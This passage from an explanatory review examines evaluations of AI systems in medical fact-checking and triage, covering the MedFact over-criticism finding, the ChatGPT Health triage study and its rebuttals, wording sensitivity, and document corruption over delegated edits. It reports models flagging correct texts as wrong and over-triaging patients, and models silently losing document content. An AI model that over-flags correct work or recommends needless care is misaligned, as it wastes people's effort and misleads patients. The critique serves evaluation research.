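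To check for leakage, the researchers gave nine models the first half of each text and asked them to continue it. The continuations shared little wording with the real second halves. This is limited evidence against leakage, because the researchers had already used language models to paraphrase the texts, so a model that had memorised an original might not reproduce the new wording. The originals were also unpublished, which is better evidence against leakage.

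*MedFact* also compares a single model with a group of agents using the same model. One method, MAD, has the agents debate over several rounds, and another, MDAgents, varies the number of agents with the difficulty of the case. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1 and for XiaoYi, a Chinese medical model. Because half the texts are correct, the share of correct texts wrongly flagged can be calculated from the published figures as recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

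| System | Errors caught (recall) | Correct texts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 91% | 75% | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with MAD | 96% | 84% | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with MDAgents | 98% | 83% | 0.70 |
| XiaoYi alone | 76% | 38% | 0.71 |
| XiaoYi with MAD | 82% | 53% | 0.70 |
| XiaoYi with MDAgents | 85% | 56% | 0.71 |

Deliberation helped both models catch more errors, but it also led them to flag many more correct texts. F1 hardly changed, so it doesn't reveal this shift. A program that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.67, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1. Three medical professionals averaged 0.75.

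He, Huang and colleagues call this over-criticism and found the same shift in all five models they tested. They suggest it occurs because an agent visibly contributes to the discussion by proposing a new error but adds nothing by agreeing that the text is correct. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Fernandez's critical Evaluator may have had a similar effect, since that pipeline never gave a favourable verdict.

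Adding three related texts to the prompt reduced DeepSeek-R1's false alarms from 75% to 49% of the correct texts, while its recall fell only from 91% to 87%. But these references came from the same collection as the test items, and some may have closely resembled the test passages. In a separate comparison, where the model also had to locate the error, texts from the collection raised its F1 from 0.61 to 0.68, while medical journals and guidelines raised it only to 0.62. As with the PolitiFact summaries, most of the benefit depended on having a source that closely matched the item.

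The false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary medical texts, because He, Huang and colleagues removed every text that all seven models in a preliminary test had judged correctly, which left the harder ones. DeepSeek-R1 was one of those seven models and XiaoYi was not, so the selection may also have made DeepSeek-R1 look worse relative to XiaoYi. Half the texts in the test contain an error, though, and the share in a published encyclopedia should be far lower. If one text in twenty contained an error and XiaoYi kept the rates in the table, about nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

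## Triage systems tested on written cases and hospital records

A wrongly flagged medical text takes up some of an editor's time, but a triage error can send someone to a doctor they don't need or leave a seriously ill person at home. The best-known test of a chatbot's triage advice, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), found both kinds of error. Published in *Nature Medicine* in February, it tested ChatGPT Health, a service for the public that OpenAI had launched in January. The tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' medical school.

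### How the ChatGPT Health test worked

The researchers wrote 30 patient scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added objective data such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. They then varied four details in each of these 60 vignettes: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of transport. Each detail had two options, which made 16 conditions per vignette and 960 responses in total. Five team members collected the responses over three days, starting a new conversation for each prompt.

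Every prompt included instructions to give a short explanation, a confidence score and a single letter. The letters stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency room now. The instructions also required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

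Three physicians independently used published guidelines to set the correct level for each vignette, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. The table shows the results for the vignettes with one correct level.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
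| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Emergency room now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Over-triage was more common than under-triage overall, at 25% of these responses against 9%. The 22% in the third row are 35 responses that sent imaginary patients without an emergency to the emergency room, because that is the only advice more urgent than seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Healthcare Brew (2026) wrongly reported that the chatbot sent no such patients there.

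### Two emergencies behind the 52%

The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four more, all with well-known warning signs: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The table shows how many responses were not urgent enough.

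| Scenario | With objective data | Symptoms and history only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Four classic emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |

The headline figure of 51.6% is the 33 errors in the first two rows divided by 64 responses. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. Across all six scenarios, the error rate is 33 out of 192, or 17%, and it falls to 3% if asthma is excluded. None of these percentages estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because each depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote. The 16 conditions do little to fix this because, as one referee pointed out, the variations hardly changed the advice. The 32 asthma responses are therefore close to repeated answers about one patient.

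Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the accuracy as an inverted U, high for the middle levels of urgency and low at both ends. When the four classic emergencies are included, accuracy on emergencies rises to 83%, above the 77% for patients who should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so accuracy no longer drops at the most urgent end. The extra scenarios may not be fully comparable, though, because the researchers ran them on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

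The asthma result is still worrying. The patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with objective data, blood oxygen was low, carbon dioxide was building up, and peak flow (how fast a person can breathe out) was 62% of the patient's best. Under the guidelines the researchers used, this combination points to impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs in its explanation, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the diabetic patient, it sometimes named the condition correctly and still gave the same advice. The researchers conclude that the tool recognises emergencies with classic signs but fails when the danger depends on how the illness is likely to develop. Two scenarios can suggest that explanation, but testing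 it would take many more emergencies of both kinds.

### Reassuring friends and laboratory results

Remarks that played down the symptoms had a clear effect only on the vignettes with two acceptable triage levels. With such a remark, 32 of 240 answers differed from the answer to the same vignette with no added details, compared with 8 of 240 without one. Psychologists call this kind of influence anchoring, because an early suggestion pulls later judgements towards it.

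However, the answers did not clearly shift towards less urgent care. Of the 40 that changed, 21 became less urgent, about as many as chance would produce. Only 3 of the 480 answers on these vignettes were less urgent than the physicians would accept, so most of the changes were harmless by their standard. On the more urgent vignettes with one correct level, under-triage was slightly less common when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms (13% against 18%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

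The test found no significant effect of race or gender, but it could have missed one. The estimated odds of under-triage were about twice as high for Black patients, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 7.5 times.

Objective data raised accuracy from 55% to 78% on the vignettes with one correct triage level. Nearly all of the benefit came from less over-triage, which fell from 95% to 34% among patients who could safely stay at home. Among the emergencies, the data made little difference to triage for asthma but may have made the diabetic patient look safer. ChatGPT Health triaged the diabetic patient correctly in all 16 responses when it had only the symptoms, but in 11 of 16 when it also had the laboratory results. Some of its explanations described the patient's normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring.

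Laboratory results also affected whether ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis line banner, which can appear when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought about a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them, although the results were normal and had no bearing on the risk. The researchers then tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, in two versions each, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses.

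The banner appeared in 17% of responses to patients who had thought of a method, 24% of responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6% of responses to the patient with passive thoughts, the least severe group. These rates come from three, three and one scenarios respectively, and they don't rise or fall steadily with severity. They support a weaker claim than that of the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, whom Mount Sinai's announcement quotes as calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The results for the first patient alone justify calling the banner unreliable.

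### Forced letters and free answers

OpenAI objected to the test's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt.

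A referee had made a similar criticism before publication. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format allows a fair comparison of the 16 conditions, and that a single-letter answer leaves little room for interpretation in the scoring. They also argued that real patients' messages would probably lead to even more errors, because the vignettes were complete and well organised. They acknowledged the forced choice as a limitation and said they had tried only one wording of the instructions.

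The first two points are good reasons for the design, but they don't show that the error rate applies to ordinary use. The third is doubtful for emergencies, because the fuller version of the diabetic case produced more errors than the shorter one. Real conversations also differ in more than the quality of the patient's first message, since the patient's answers to a chatbot's follow-up questions, such as whether the wheezing is getting worse, may add information that the vignette left out.

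Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They used language models to write 17 new scenarios, which they gave to five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one condition, the models received instructions like those in the original test. In the other, they received a message in a patient's everyday language and could answer freely, and two language models then classified each answer by level of urgency. Accuracy was 63.6% with the instructions and 70.1% without them.

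The format had a far larger effect on answers about asthma. When the researchers removed only the requirement to choose a letter, three of the five models went from mostly wrong to always right. The other two were always right in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that forcing a model to choose a letter can make it look dangerous even if it would recommend emergency care in its own words.

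They also ran a small check with the original researchers' asthma prompt, and the results complicate the conclusion. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care. The last two columns use the original patient, described by symptoms only, in one of the 16 conditions. That condition included a remark that played down the symptoms and an obstacle to getting care.

| Model | New asthma case, letter | New asthma case, free text | Original case, original format | Original case, format removed |
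|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 4 |

On the new case, every model recommended emergency care every time when answering in free text. On the original case, one of 20 free-text answers recommended it, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse in free text than when forced to choose a letter. There are too few runs to say much about any one model. But if the forced letter were the main cause of the errors, removing it should have helped on both cases. The new case may simply describe a more obvious emergency.

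Another result counts against the title's claim that model capability isn't the cause. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 all 16 symptoms-only versions of the original asthma prompt, keeping the requirement to answer with a letter, and it recommended emergency care every time. ChatGPT Health had done so once in 16. The format was the same, so the difference must come from the model or the product around it. The original study's log lists a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, as the one ChatGPT Health used at the time. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia.

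Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only 7 of the 16 asthma versions. Remarks that played down the symptoms also strongly affected its recommendations. For the diabetic patient, it recommended emergency care in all eight versions without such a remark and in one of the eight with it. In the original test, these remarks had no clear effect on the triage of emergencies, so the result for one model does not carry over to another.

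Scoring free-text answers adds uncertainty. The two judging models agreed on 95% of answers in the main experiment, but in the small check they gave opposite ratings to three answers about the diabetic patient. One classified the advice as emergency care and the other as staying at home. The same text could hardly support both ratings. The new study uses A for emergency care and the original prompt uses A for staying at home, so one model may have applied the wrong lettering. A clinician could resolve this by reading the three answers.

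Fraile Navarro and colleagues show convincingly that the format can greatly change a triage score. They don't show that ChatGPT Health would have advised the asthma patient correctly in ordinary use. They also don't test OpenAI's main point, because the models they tested also received a single message and couldn't ask the patient anything.

### Changing the wording

In the study, the models' recommendations varied with how the case was written, even when they had to answer by choosing a letter. The five models recommended emergency care for the asthma case in 10 of 25 answers when it was written as a structured medical summary, in 12 of 25 when the patient described the attack in everyday language, and in all 25 when the patient's message was short. The short message also left out details, some of which may have been reassuring, so it differed in more than wording.

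*Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026) better isolates the effect of wording and compares the models with physicians. The researchers collected 1,954 cases from patients' posts on Reddit, messages from cancer patients, and medical teaching and exam questions. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the cases while keeping the medical content as unchanged as possible. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made the tone more colourful or more uncertain, but only in the patients' own messages.

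Five models and ten physicians answered three yes-or-no questions about the cases: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. Each version shown to physicians was judged by three of them, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer on the original version was the reference label for all versions.

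On the original cases, GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate and the physicians 90.5%, but each physician's vote helped to decide the label. When three people vote on a yes-or-no question, at most one can be in the minority. If their votes split on a share *q* of the questions, their average accuracy is 1 − *q*/3, so it can't fall below 67%. An accuracy of 90.5% would mean that they split on 28.5% of the questions. A model has no vote, so the same score is harder for it to reach.

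The rewrites lowered the models' accuracy by very different amounts. A colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points with every kind of rewrite, while MedGemma-27B, a medical model that started with the lowest accuracy, never lost more than 3.6.

The rewriting might have accidentally changed the medical content. If a colourful version makes the pain sound worse, a model that switches to recommending a visit may be correct. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the cases in which the physicians' majority answer had changed. The table shows the change in accuracy on the remaining cases, in percentage points, averaged across the four kinds of rewrite.

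| Question | Physicians | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1-32B | MedGemma-27B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | +0.5 | −2.2 | −0.7 | −3.7 | −4.6 | −6.9 |
| Visit in person | +0.5 | −6.0 | −12.5 | −0.2 | −2.5 | −16.3 |
| Test or referral | +1.4 | −2.6 | −19.5 | +0.1 | −3.4 | −15.6 |
| All three | +0.8 | −3.6 | −14.2 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −13.0 |

This is good evidence that some models react to wording that leaves physicians' collective judgement unchanged, but poor evidence that physicians are steadier than models. The researchers kept only the cases on which the physicians had been steady, so the physicians' average could hardly have moved much. For a fair comparison, one group of physicians could select the cases and a second group could judge both the original and rewritten versions.

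Most of the models' errors were recommendations for too much care. They recommended unnecessary visits, tests and referrals more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. Qwen2.5-32B was an exception on the question about managing at home, where some rewrites led it to withhold needed care more often. The tendency to recommend too much care is compatible with ChatGPT Health's advice to the asthma patient, which would count as correct here. These questions can't detect an error about how soon the patient needs help, because a visit in person could mean a clinic the next day or an emergency department within the hour.

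Spelling mistakes and missing words may do less harm than a change of tone. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, added typing errors to text, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons. It fell by more than half in 15, and deletions did the most damage. The tasks were judging the emotion in tweets, classifying medical abstracts and answering questions about medical notes. None involved triage, where a missing word, such as the "no" in "no chest pain", could matter far more.

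### Changing the order and amount of evidence

Follow-up questions can help only if a model uses the answers. Srirag and colleagues, whose triage conversations between nurses and patients were described earlier, tested whether models do. They first gave six models 425 complete hospital records and asked for an ESI level. Agreement with the recorded level, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.59 for GPT-5.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6.

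The researchers then used conversations that other models had written from the same records. They stopped each conversation at five points and asked for a triage level each time. The first point was after four turns, when the patient had stated the main complaint, and the last was at the end of the conversation. At all five points, every model agreed less with the recorded levels than it had when given the complete record. Giving the models more of the conversation did not significantly improve agreement, and some models got worse. The results were similar with 50 conversations that two emergency clinicians had written by hand.

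At the final stop, the models had the whole conversation, so missing turns can't explain the remaining gap. The conversations may have left out something from the records, or the models may perform better with a list of complaints and vital signs than with a dialogue. As an earlier section reported, three expert clinicians did very well on 50 of the model-written conversations, so those conversations must contain most of what a reader needs.

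Srirag and colleagues removed or rearranged turns to find out which parts of the conversations the models used. Deleting the opening turns, which contained the main complaint, lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first stop, and the loss persisted. Deleting later turns made almost no difference. The researchers describe the models as anchored on the complaint, but when they moved it to the end, agreement at the final stop returned to its original level. This suggests that the models relied more on the complaint's content than on its position at the start. Order still mattered somewhat, since shuffling all the turns also changed the scores.

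In another experiment, the models could choose when to stop and assign a triage level. Most stopped a quarter or half of the way through the remaining conversation, while the clinicians usually waited longer. On the same 50 conversations, the best model reached a kappa of 0.295, compared with at least 0.887 for each clinician. Two smaller models scored almost zero, hardly better than chance.

The models did detect important details in the later turns. Claude and GPT-5.5 together identified an average of 3.8 warning signs in each model-written conversation with a level 1 patient, compared with 1.8 for level 5. Yet the extra evidence seems to have moved the models away from the correct answer. For the four models whose internal probabilities were available, Srirag and colleagues calculated the surprisal of the correct level, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. Average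 surprisal rose by between 0.74 and 1.82 from the first stop to the last, so the typical probability of the correct level fell to between about a half (*e*^−0.74 ≈ 0.48) and a sixth (*e*^−1.82 ≈ 0.16) of its starting value.

The models' answers clustered at ESI 2 and 3. The test had roughly equal numbers of patients at each level, so the models tended to underestimate the urgency of the most critical patients and overestimate that of the least urgent. Asking the models to reason longer or to plan before answering did not remove the problem.

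These results weaken the idea that a longer conversation alone would have corrected ChatGPT Health's advice, but they don't refute it, because the nurse in each conversation chose the questions and the models only processed the answers. If a model generated the questions, they may cover the details that leave its assessment uncertain. Assigning the exact ESI level is also harder than choosing between going to hospital now and waiting a day.

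### Changing the dataset

Developers can also tune a triage system to a set of cases, and then it matters whether the improvement carries over to other cases. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* tuned its systems with an automatic search that left the language model's weights unchanged. The search started with several hand-written programs that used the model to choose a triage level. A second copy of the model rewrote the programs' prompts and rules, the search scored each new version, and the better ones were rewritten again.

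One experiment used the Semigran vignettes, 45 cases that researchers have used since 2015 to test online symptom checkers. Each patient needs emergency care, a non-urgent medical visit or only self-care. The search rewarded accuracy and gave extra weight to emergency recall, the share of emergencies that the program identifies. The table shows the best starting program and the best program the search produced.

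| | Accuracy | Emergency recall | Non-emergency recall | Self-care recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 77.3% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| After the search | 87.1% | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

In both rows, the simple average of the three recalls equals the accuracy, apart from rounding, which is consistent with a set of 15 cases of each kind. The large rise in emergency recall therefore means that the program recognised five or six more emergency vignettes. The search had also tuned the program on the same cases, so the 87.1% measures how well it fitted them and doesn't show how it would do on new patients.

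On a second set of vignettes, by Levine and colleagues, the tuned program identified every emergency, but its overall accuracy was 75.1%. In most of its errors, it classified patients who needed a non-urgent visit as emergencies. The study calls this safety-oriented transfer with some specialisation to the Semigran cases, which fairly describes the direction of the errors. The 12-point drop does not by itself show that the search made the program worse on new cases, since the Levine vignettes may be harder for any program. Testing that would require comparing the tuned program with the starting program on the Levine vignettes.

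Perfect emergency recall also means less when a program over-triages, because a program that called every patient an emergency would achieve it too. The reward used during the search may have encouraged over-triage, since it gave extra credit for catching emergencies but counted sending a patient to hospital unnecessarily as only one error in the accuracy.

A second experiment used records from the Boston emergency department, with ESI levels as the labels, and this time used separate data for the search, the selection and the final test. On 2,000 test patients, the best program gave the exact level for 62.0%, compared with 56.7% for the most accurate hand-written program. It severely under-triaged 1.2% of patients (about 24), compared with 3.6% (about 72) for another hand-written program, which voted over several answers.

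The study also reports a range accuracy of 77.0%, counting an answer as correct if it is exact or one level too urgent. Subtracting the exact answers shows that the program rated 15% of patients one level too urgent. For the remaining 23%, its answer was not urgent enough or at least two levels too urgent. Range accuracy was part of the score that the search was designed to raise, so this experiment, too, rewarded the program for erring towards urgency.

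The gain of five points is more trustworthy than the one on the Semigran vignettes, because the test patients were not used in the search. The 62% score is harder to judge. Always answering level 3 would score about 54% if the test patients had the hospital's usual mix of levels. The program's labels also come from nurses, with the errors described in earlier sections.

### What hospital records add and omit

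Hospital records offer many more patients than vignettes do. With 2,000 patients, the margin of error on the program's 62% accuracy is about two points either way, as long as future patients resemble those in the test. The ChatGPT Health test had only two patients with evolving emergencies. Records also contain unclear and atypical cases that a physician might not think to write. They often show what happened to the patient afterward, so researchers can check a program without relying on the triage level the nurse assigned.

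By the time a patient's record is complete, a nurse has decided which questions to ask, which answers to write down and how to turn the patient's words into medical terms. Srirag and colleagues make this point about earlier tests, which reported that models came close to physicians on completed records. The models they tested did much better with records than with conversations, even though both described the same patients. A good score on records may therefore depend partly on the nurse's work, and a hospital that replaced the nurse's interview with a chatbot would lose that help.

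Records can also include information that staff learned only after triage. The program in the Boston experiment received each patient's history of present illness, which a physician usually writes after examining the patient. It may mention details that the triage nurse did not yet know, or leave out harmless symptoms that seemed important when the patient arrived. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only entries time-stamped before the triage decision, if the hospital kept time stamps.

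Other information never reaches the record, such as confusion that a nurse sees but doesn't write down. If a model working from the record rates the patient as less urgent than the nurse did, it appears to have made an error of judgement, when it was missing the observation that the nurse's rating depended on.

Emergency department records include only patients who arrive, which is their largest gap for evaluating a service like ChatGPT Health. They omit people who stay at home with a mild sore throat, as well as people who stay at home with a dangerous asthma attack and recover. To find out whether a chatbot sends the right people to hospital, researchers need to follow both the people it sends and the people it advises to wait.

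## Why performance falls more in one domain than in another

Suppose a developer adds a step to a pipeline, and accuracy falls by ten points on triage notes and by eight on political claims. The step may do more damage in medicine, or the gap may come from how the evaluators measured the loss. The cause matters because more evidence or a better prompt may fix a problem in the domain, but no change to the pipeline will fix a problem in the measurement.

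### Causes in the domain

The most basic domain-related reason is that inputs differ in whether they contain the information needed for the decision. The note about the pale, sweating man with crushing chest pain contains enough for a nurse to choose ESI 2, and rewriting it can remove the pallor and sweating. The claim that a city has lost half its police officers doesn't include the staffing figures needed to check it, so rewriting can't remove them. Rewriting can still remove wording that helps the model guess, such as an exaggerated phrase, so performance may still fall substantially.

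Information from training can also compensate for detail lost in the Evaluator's output. If an Evaluator makes a famous claim less specific, the Decider may still identify the claim and reproduce the fact-checkers' verdict from its training data, but that data contains nothing about a newly arrived patient.

Labels also differ in how far apart they are. In fact-checking, a slight change of emphasis can move a claim from half-true to barely-true. In triage, the distance between levels varies along the scale. One more type of test can separate level 3 from level 4, but a patient at level 1 needs a life-saving intervention.

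Finally, using the same prompt for every task does not ensure a fair comparison, because the prompt may suit one task better than another. An instruction to evaluate a text critically makes sense for a politician's claim, but with a film review it might lead the model to assess how well the reviewer argued instead of how much the reviewer liked the film.

### A score that reverses the ranking

Here are the opening figures again, with invented starting levels. The triage task has five labels and the fact-checking task has six.

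| | Triage | Fact-checking | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the change | 80% | 36% | |
| Accuracy after the change | 70% | 28% | |
| Fall in percentage points | 10 | 8 | Triage |
| Fall relative to the starting accuracy | 12.5% | 22% | Fact-checking |
| Relative fall after correcting for chance | 17% | 41% | Fact-checking |
| Increase in the number of errors | 50% | 12.5% | Triage |

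The correction for chance subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1/5 for triage and 1/6 for fact-checking. If *A*₀ is the accuracy before the change, *A*₁ the accuracy after it and *g* the accuracy of guessing, then

corrected relative fall = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / (*A*₀ − *g*)

For triage this is 10/60, or 17%. For fact-checking it is 8/19.3, or 41%.

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. A hospital needs the fall in percentage points to know how many more patients per hundred will get the wrong triage level, while a researcher studying how much skill the system retained needs the corrected figure.

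The correction for guessing also depends on how guessing is defined. In the PolitiFact sample described earlier, a program that always answered "false" would have been right 31% of the time. The fact-checking system starts five points above that baseline and ends three points below it.

A low starting score can completely hide damage. A system that is already guessing among five labels will score about 20% before and after almost any change, and its stable score can be mistaken for robustness.

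Wrong reference labels also usually shrink the measured drop in performance, as an earlier section showed, and they shrink it more in the domain with more wrong labels.

When samples are small, performance can appear to fall more in one domain than in another by chance. Suppose a change turns 15% of answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right in each of two domains, so the true loss is ten points in both. The margin of error on the difference between the two measured losses is about 17 points with 50 items per domain and about five points with 500.

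### What the theory of domain adaptation offers

Computer scientists have a mathematical account of what happens when a classifier moves to a new domain. Its best-known result is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2007 and developed further in 2010. For a classifier *h* that chooses between two labels,

*ε*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *ε*ₛ(*h*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + *λ*

The left side is the classifier's error rate in the new, or target, domain, *T*. The first term on the right is its error rate in the source domain, *S*, where it learned the task.

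The second term, ½*d*, measures how different the source and target texts are. Any two classifiers from *H*, the set under consideration, disagree on some share of the source texts and some share of the target texts. ½*d* is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair in *H*.

The last term, *λ*, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier in *H* can achieve. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), if *λ* is too large, a classifier trained on the source domain is not guaranteed to do well in the target domain.

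The classic example is sorting product reviews into positive and negative. A classifier trained on book reviews learns that "gripping" is praise. Reviews of kitchen appliances contain words it has rarely seen, such as "leaks", and this mismatch raises the second term. Other words appear in both domains but change meaning. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller and a complaint about an oven. If every classifier in *H* gives each word one fixed weight, none can handle "unpredictable" correctly in both domains, so *λ* rises.

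Suppose the classifier gets 10% of book reviews wrong, ½*d* is 0.12 and *λ* is 0.05. The bound then guarantees an error rate of at most 27% on appliance reviews, though the true rate could be far lower. *UDALM* (2021) summarizes the intuition that a classifier with a small error in the source domain should also have a small error in a similar target domain.

The formula gives no usable number for a prompted language model. Here, *H* contains every classifier that the model can become under some prompt. One prompt might ask the model to sort texts into two groups, and a second might add an instruction to give the opposite answer whenever the text describes a patient. If the model follows both prompts, the two classifiers agree on every film review and disagree on every triage note. This makes ½*d* equal to 1, its maximum, so the bound is 100% or more and excludes no possible error rate.

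Restricting *H* to one fixed prompt doesn't help. The second term becomes zero because a classifier never disagrees with itself, but *λ* becomes the sum of that classifier's errors in the source and target domains. The bound on target-domain error then includes the target-domain error itself.

*λ* is a problem even for simpler classifiers. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains that researchers can estimate the divergence from data but typically assume *λ* is small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes *λ* as a term that nobody can estimate, reflecting how hard the move between domains is. Estimating it would require correct labels from the target domain, and anyone who had those could measure the error there directly.

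The bound also assumes that the labels mean the same thing in both domains. "Positive" is the same kind of judgement for a book and an oven, but it doesn't correspond to any level of medical urgency. Because the bound gives only a maximum for the error, it can't be used to rank domains by how much performance they will lose. It does separate two explanations that people often confuse, unfamiliar inputs and a difference in the correct rule. More varied examples might help with unfamiliar inputs, but they can't make one rule fit two tasks that need different ones.

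### Two explanations for one pipeline

Fernandez explains the ranking of the three domains differently in the two versions of the paper. In version 1, political claims ranked worst and triage notes best, "despite comparable input separation". Fernandez suggests that triage categories are more operational, or that they are clearer from the texts, while fact-checking depends on finer judgements.

The paper's own measure doesn't support the plausible explanation that triage notes signal their labels more clearly than political claims do. If they did, their input separation should have been clearly higher, but it was 0.4433, against 0.4345 for political claims, a difference of 2%.

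How well the prompt fits each domain could explain the order just as well. The specialised triage prompt described earlier reduced compression on triage notes by about 15 points, whereas the gap between film reviews and triage notes under the shared prompt was only 7 points. On political claims, compression ranged from about 1% to over 40% depending on the Evaluator. The prompt therefore matters at least as much as the domain, and a comparison with one shared prompt can't separate their effects.

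Version 2 ranks film reviews worst and attributes this ranking to differences in input separation. The table shows its figures. The fall in separation is calculated from the other two columns.

| Domain | Input separation | Fall in separation | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political claims | 0.148 | 0.015 | 10.3% |
| Film reviews | 0.208 | 0.059 | 28.2% |
| Triage notes | 0.443 | 0.040 | 9.1% |

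Percentage compression does not rise or fall steadily with input separation, so input separation does not determine it. Political claims have the lowest separation and triage notes the highest, yet their compression is almost the same. Film reviews, which fall between them in separation, are compressed the most. The comparison also depends on the score used, because triage notes lose the smallest percentage of their separation, but their absolute loss is more than twice that of political claims.

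An earlier section showed that the input separation score depends heavily on how many texts have each label, so the difference between domains may come from sampling rather than from the domains themselves. If version 2 used more claims than triage notes, sampling would account for part of the difference.

Fernandez also proposes a geometric explanation, in which performance falls by different amounts because domains differ in intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of independent ways their embeddings vary). Measuring intrinsic dimension at each stage is reasonable, but three domains are too few to test the explanation. Three domains can be ranked in six orders, so an irrelevant property has a one-in-six chance of matching the observed order, and a one-in-three chance if the reverse order also counts as a match.

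### Fifty-two kinds of document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) covers many more domains. The three Microsoft researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, including Python code, accounting, recipes and music notation.

A model received a document and an editing instruction, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense. In a new session, the model received the result and an instruction to merge the files again. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference counts as damage. Ten of these round trips made a sequence of 20 edits.

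This design avoids several of the measurement problems above. Every document starts at 100%, there are no labels to guess, and the original serves as the reference, so no one has to decide the right answer.

In the study by Laban and colleagues, the three best models lost an average of about 25% of the content after 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Losses varied greatly by domain. The study counts a model as ready to work unsupervised in a domain if it scores at least 98%. In Python, 17 of the 19 models met this standard, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met it in only 11 of the 52 domains.

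The researchers looked for causes by comparing GPT 5.2's scores after a single round trip with properties of the documents. Average scores ranged from 97.3% for science and engineering to 89.9% for everyday documents. The model did better on repetitive text and worse on text that resembled ordinary prose.

These effects are real but small. Repetitiveness had the strongest effect, with a difference between groups of 0.26 standard deviations. If the two groups are equal in size, that accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Resemblance to prose also doesn't predict how the five broad categories rank. Creative and media documents were the most prose-like on average, yet they scored higher than structured records and everyday documents.

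Some of the variation between domains may come from the scoring. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each domain. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% and the tips for 20%. They checked that removing half of a document's sections never left a score above 50%. However, a program could pass this check and still be stricter than the others, which would make its domain look more fragile than it is.

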